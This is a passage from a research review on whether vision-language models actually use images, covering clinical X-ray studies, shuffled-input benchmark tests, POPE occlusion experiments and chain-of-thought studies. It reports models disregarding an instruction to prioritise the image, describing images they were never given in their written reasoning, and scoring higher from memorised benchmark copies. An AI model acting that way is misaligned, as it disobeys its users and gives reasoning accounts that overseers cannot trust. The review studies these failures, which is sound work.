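Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave eight models a chest X-ray with text from the patient's records and asked whether the X-ray was normal. They used 1,000 cases, half of them normal, and took all their donors from the opposite class. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025:

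| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Matching X-ray and text | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray from the opposite class | 82% | 82% |
| Text from the opposite class | 18% | 17% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |

A model that follows the text alone should produce these results. If it predicts the right label from the text in 83% of cases, it should predict the original label in about 17% when the text is replaced with text from the opposite class. Both models could get some information from the X-ray, as the last row shows, but the X-ray had almost no effect on their accuracy once they had the text.

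How far the models are at fault depends on the text, which Restrepo and colleagues describe in some places as the radiologist's report and in others as the patient's clinical history. The labels for this collection come from radiologists' reports, so a model given the report has more or less been given the label, and following the report would be the best strategy on ordinary items. But the researchers also instructed the models to prioritise the image over the text, and this made no meaningful difference. So whatever the weaknesses of the benchmark, the models failed to follow an instruction about which input to use.

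Other medical results are harder to attribute to either the model or the benchmark. Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar image from an item with a different answer. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48–61 points on general ones. The models may have relied less on the medical images. The original answer could also still be correct for the new image, because medical images of the same kind look very alike and the new image's answer may belong to a different question.

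Images help on at least two medical benchmarks, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. *MedProb* (2026) trained simple decoders to answer the questions from the internal features of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen3-VL-8B. Decoders retrained with the wrong image for each question scored 6.2 to 18.3 points lower. This shows that the features contain useful information from the images, but not that the models use it in their own answers.

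### Benchmarks that one input can solve

The test can also compare benchmarks. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, applied it to 23 sets of multiple-choice questions about images. They shuffled the images, then the questions, then both, and took the majority answer of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. These are four of the results:

| Benchmark | Unaltered | Images shuffled | Questions shuffled | Both shuffled |
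|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| AI2D | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| MMBench (Chinese version) | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |

The questions in POPE are about whether particular objects appear in a photograph, and each photograph comes with some questions whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no. A model therefore gets little from the photograph or the question alone. Only three of the other benchmarks (MME, COCO and V*) showed a similar pattern.

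AI2D consists of questions about diagrams. The models got 61% right when given a random diagram, so general knowledge must be enough to answer many of the questions. For example, anyone who knows how many layers the Earth has can answer a question about that without the diagram.

On MMBench, the models scored 70% with random questions, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to the images. But in their examples, the answer options, a third component of the input, stay with the image when the question changes. A model could infer most of the original question from a picture of two animals and the options "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The 70% therefore measures what a model can do with the image and the options together.

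Larger models did not necessarily make more use of the images. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, accuracy rose from 42% for the smallest of the three models to 49% for the largest. With the images shuffled, it rose from 35% to 42%, so shuffling lowered accuracy by 7 points for both models. On AI2D, accuracy rose by 7 points with the right images and by 8 with random ones. These gains probably came from better knowledge or better guessing, and a developer could easily have mistaken them for progress in vision.

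An average over a whole benchmark can hide opposite results on different types of question. On COCO, the models correctly answered 54% of questions about the relative position of objects when given random photographs, compared with 32% when both inputs were shuffled. On counting questions, they scored 4% with random photographs and 22% with both inputs shuffled. A random photograph rarely contains the object to be counted, so the models probably chose the lowest number among the answer choices.

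### Questions that need an image but not much detail

POPE passes the test for needing both inputs, but a model can do fairly well on it with a badly damaged photograph. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*. With no image, six scored 50% or 51% on POPE and the other scored 57%, so the paper's heading "Vision is not Needed" overstates the result. With three quarters of the photograph blacked out, the models still scored 76–81%, compared with 94–98% normally.

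One explanation is the surrounding scene, since a model that sees part of a kitchen can often guess correctly whether there is a sink. Lan and colleagues tested this by using an image generator to replace the object in each photograph with something unrelated, which changed the correct answer from yes to no. Six models still answered yes in between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. Unless many of the edits failed, these answers are the models' errors.

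Blacking out the object gave less decisive results. When the researchers covered only the object's pixels, the models answered yes in 67–94% of cases, but the black shape could still reveal what the object was. Covering the whole area with a black rectangle lowered the range to 44–84%.

They also recorded the answer margin, the same measure that Ma and Lin used in the crossed design. Covering or replacing the object reduced the margin in favour of yes, but often not enough to change the answer to no. The object therefore influenced the models even in many cases where their answer stayed the same.

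### Questions that only one input can answer

If a model gives the same answer after the image is changed, it may have ignored the image, or the image may have been irrelevant to the question. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates these cases. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions about an image and its caption. Another model tried to answer each question from the image alone, from the caption alone, and from both. They kept a question as image-based only if this second model answered correctly from the image alone and from both, but not from the caption alone. They used the same rule for caption-based questions, with the image and caption swapped.

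This procedure rejected about three quarters of the candidates. Two people then checked 250 of the remaining questions and found that 97.6% and 96.8% of them could be answered from only one of the two inputs.

A caption should not change a model's answer to an image-based question, so Zhou and colleagues counted every switch to a wrong answer as an error. They took the questions that each of seven open models had answered correctly from the image alone, and added the caption. Between 3.4% (for InternVL3-8B) and 13.6% (for LLaVA-1.5-7B) of these answers became wrong. Other text of the same length did less harm than the real caption, so longer prompts were not the main cause. These rates overstate any drop in accuracy, because the caption also corrected some answers that had been wrong.

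Adding an irrelevant image to caption-based questions changed at most 0.5% of the correct answers. This is weak evidence that text dominates images, because every model had answered at least 99% of the questions correctly from the caption alone, so they were probably too easy for an irrelevant image to affect the answers. In the same comparison on 4,757 harder questions from existing benchmarks, irrelevant images did more harm than irrelevant text in four models, irrelevant text did more harm in two, and InternVL3-8B showed no clear difference.

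Models were generally more easily distracted from the kind of input they were worse at using. Across the seven small open models, the difference between accuracy from text alone and accuracy from images alone correlated at 0.86 with the difference between the two rates of distraction. Seven models are too few to settle how general this is, but they are enough to show that text is not always the more distracting input.

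### Written reasoning about images

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't reliably show whether they used the image. Asadi and colleagues found that models given no image described one anyway, and that the description fitted the answer that followed. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote when they had the image. Mentioning the benchmark's name also raised accuracy significantly, probably because the models had learned patterns from published copies of it.

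Models also rarely point out that an image does not match the text. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) paired clinical text with mismatched medical images and counted how often models pointed out the mismatch. Claude 3.5 did so in 35.0% of cases, Llama-3.2-Vision in 15.3%, GPT-4o in 8.8% and Qwen2-VL in 1.0%. A model that does not mention a mismatch may still have used the wrong image, so these figures do not measure reliance the way a change of answer does.

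A model's written reasoning can become an input that competes with the image. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swapped the image after a model had written some of its reasoning, then let the model continue with full access to the new image. Models became worse at re-examining the image as the experiment kept more of their earlier reasoning, and models trained to reason at length declined most sharply. A tester who shuffles images should therefore start each run afresh, because leftover reasoning can carry information about the original image into the altered item.
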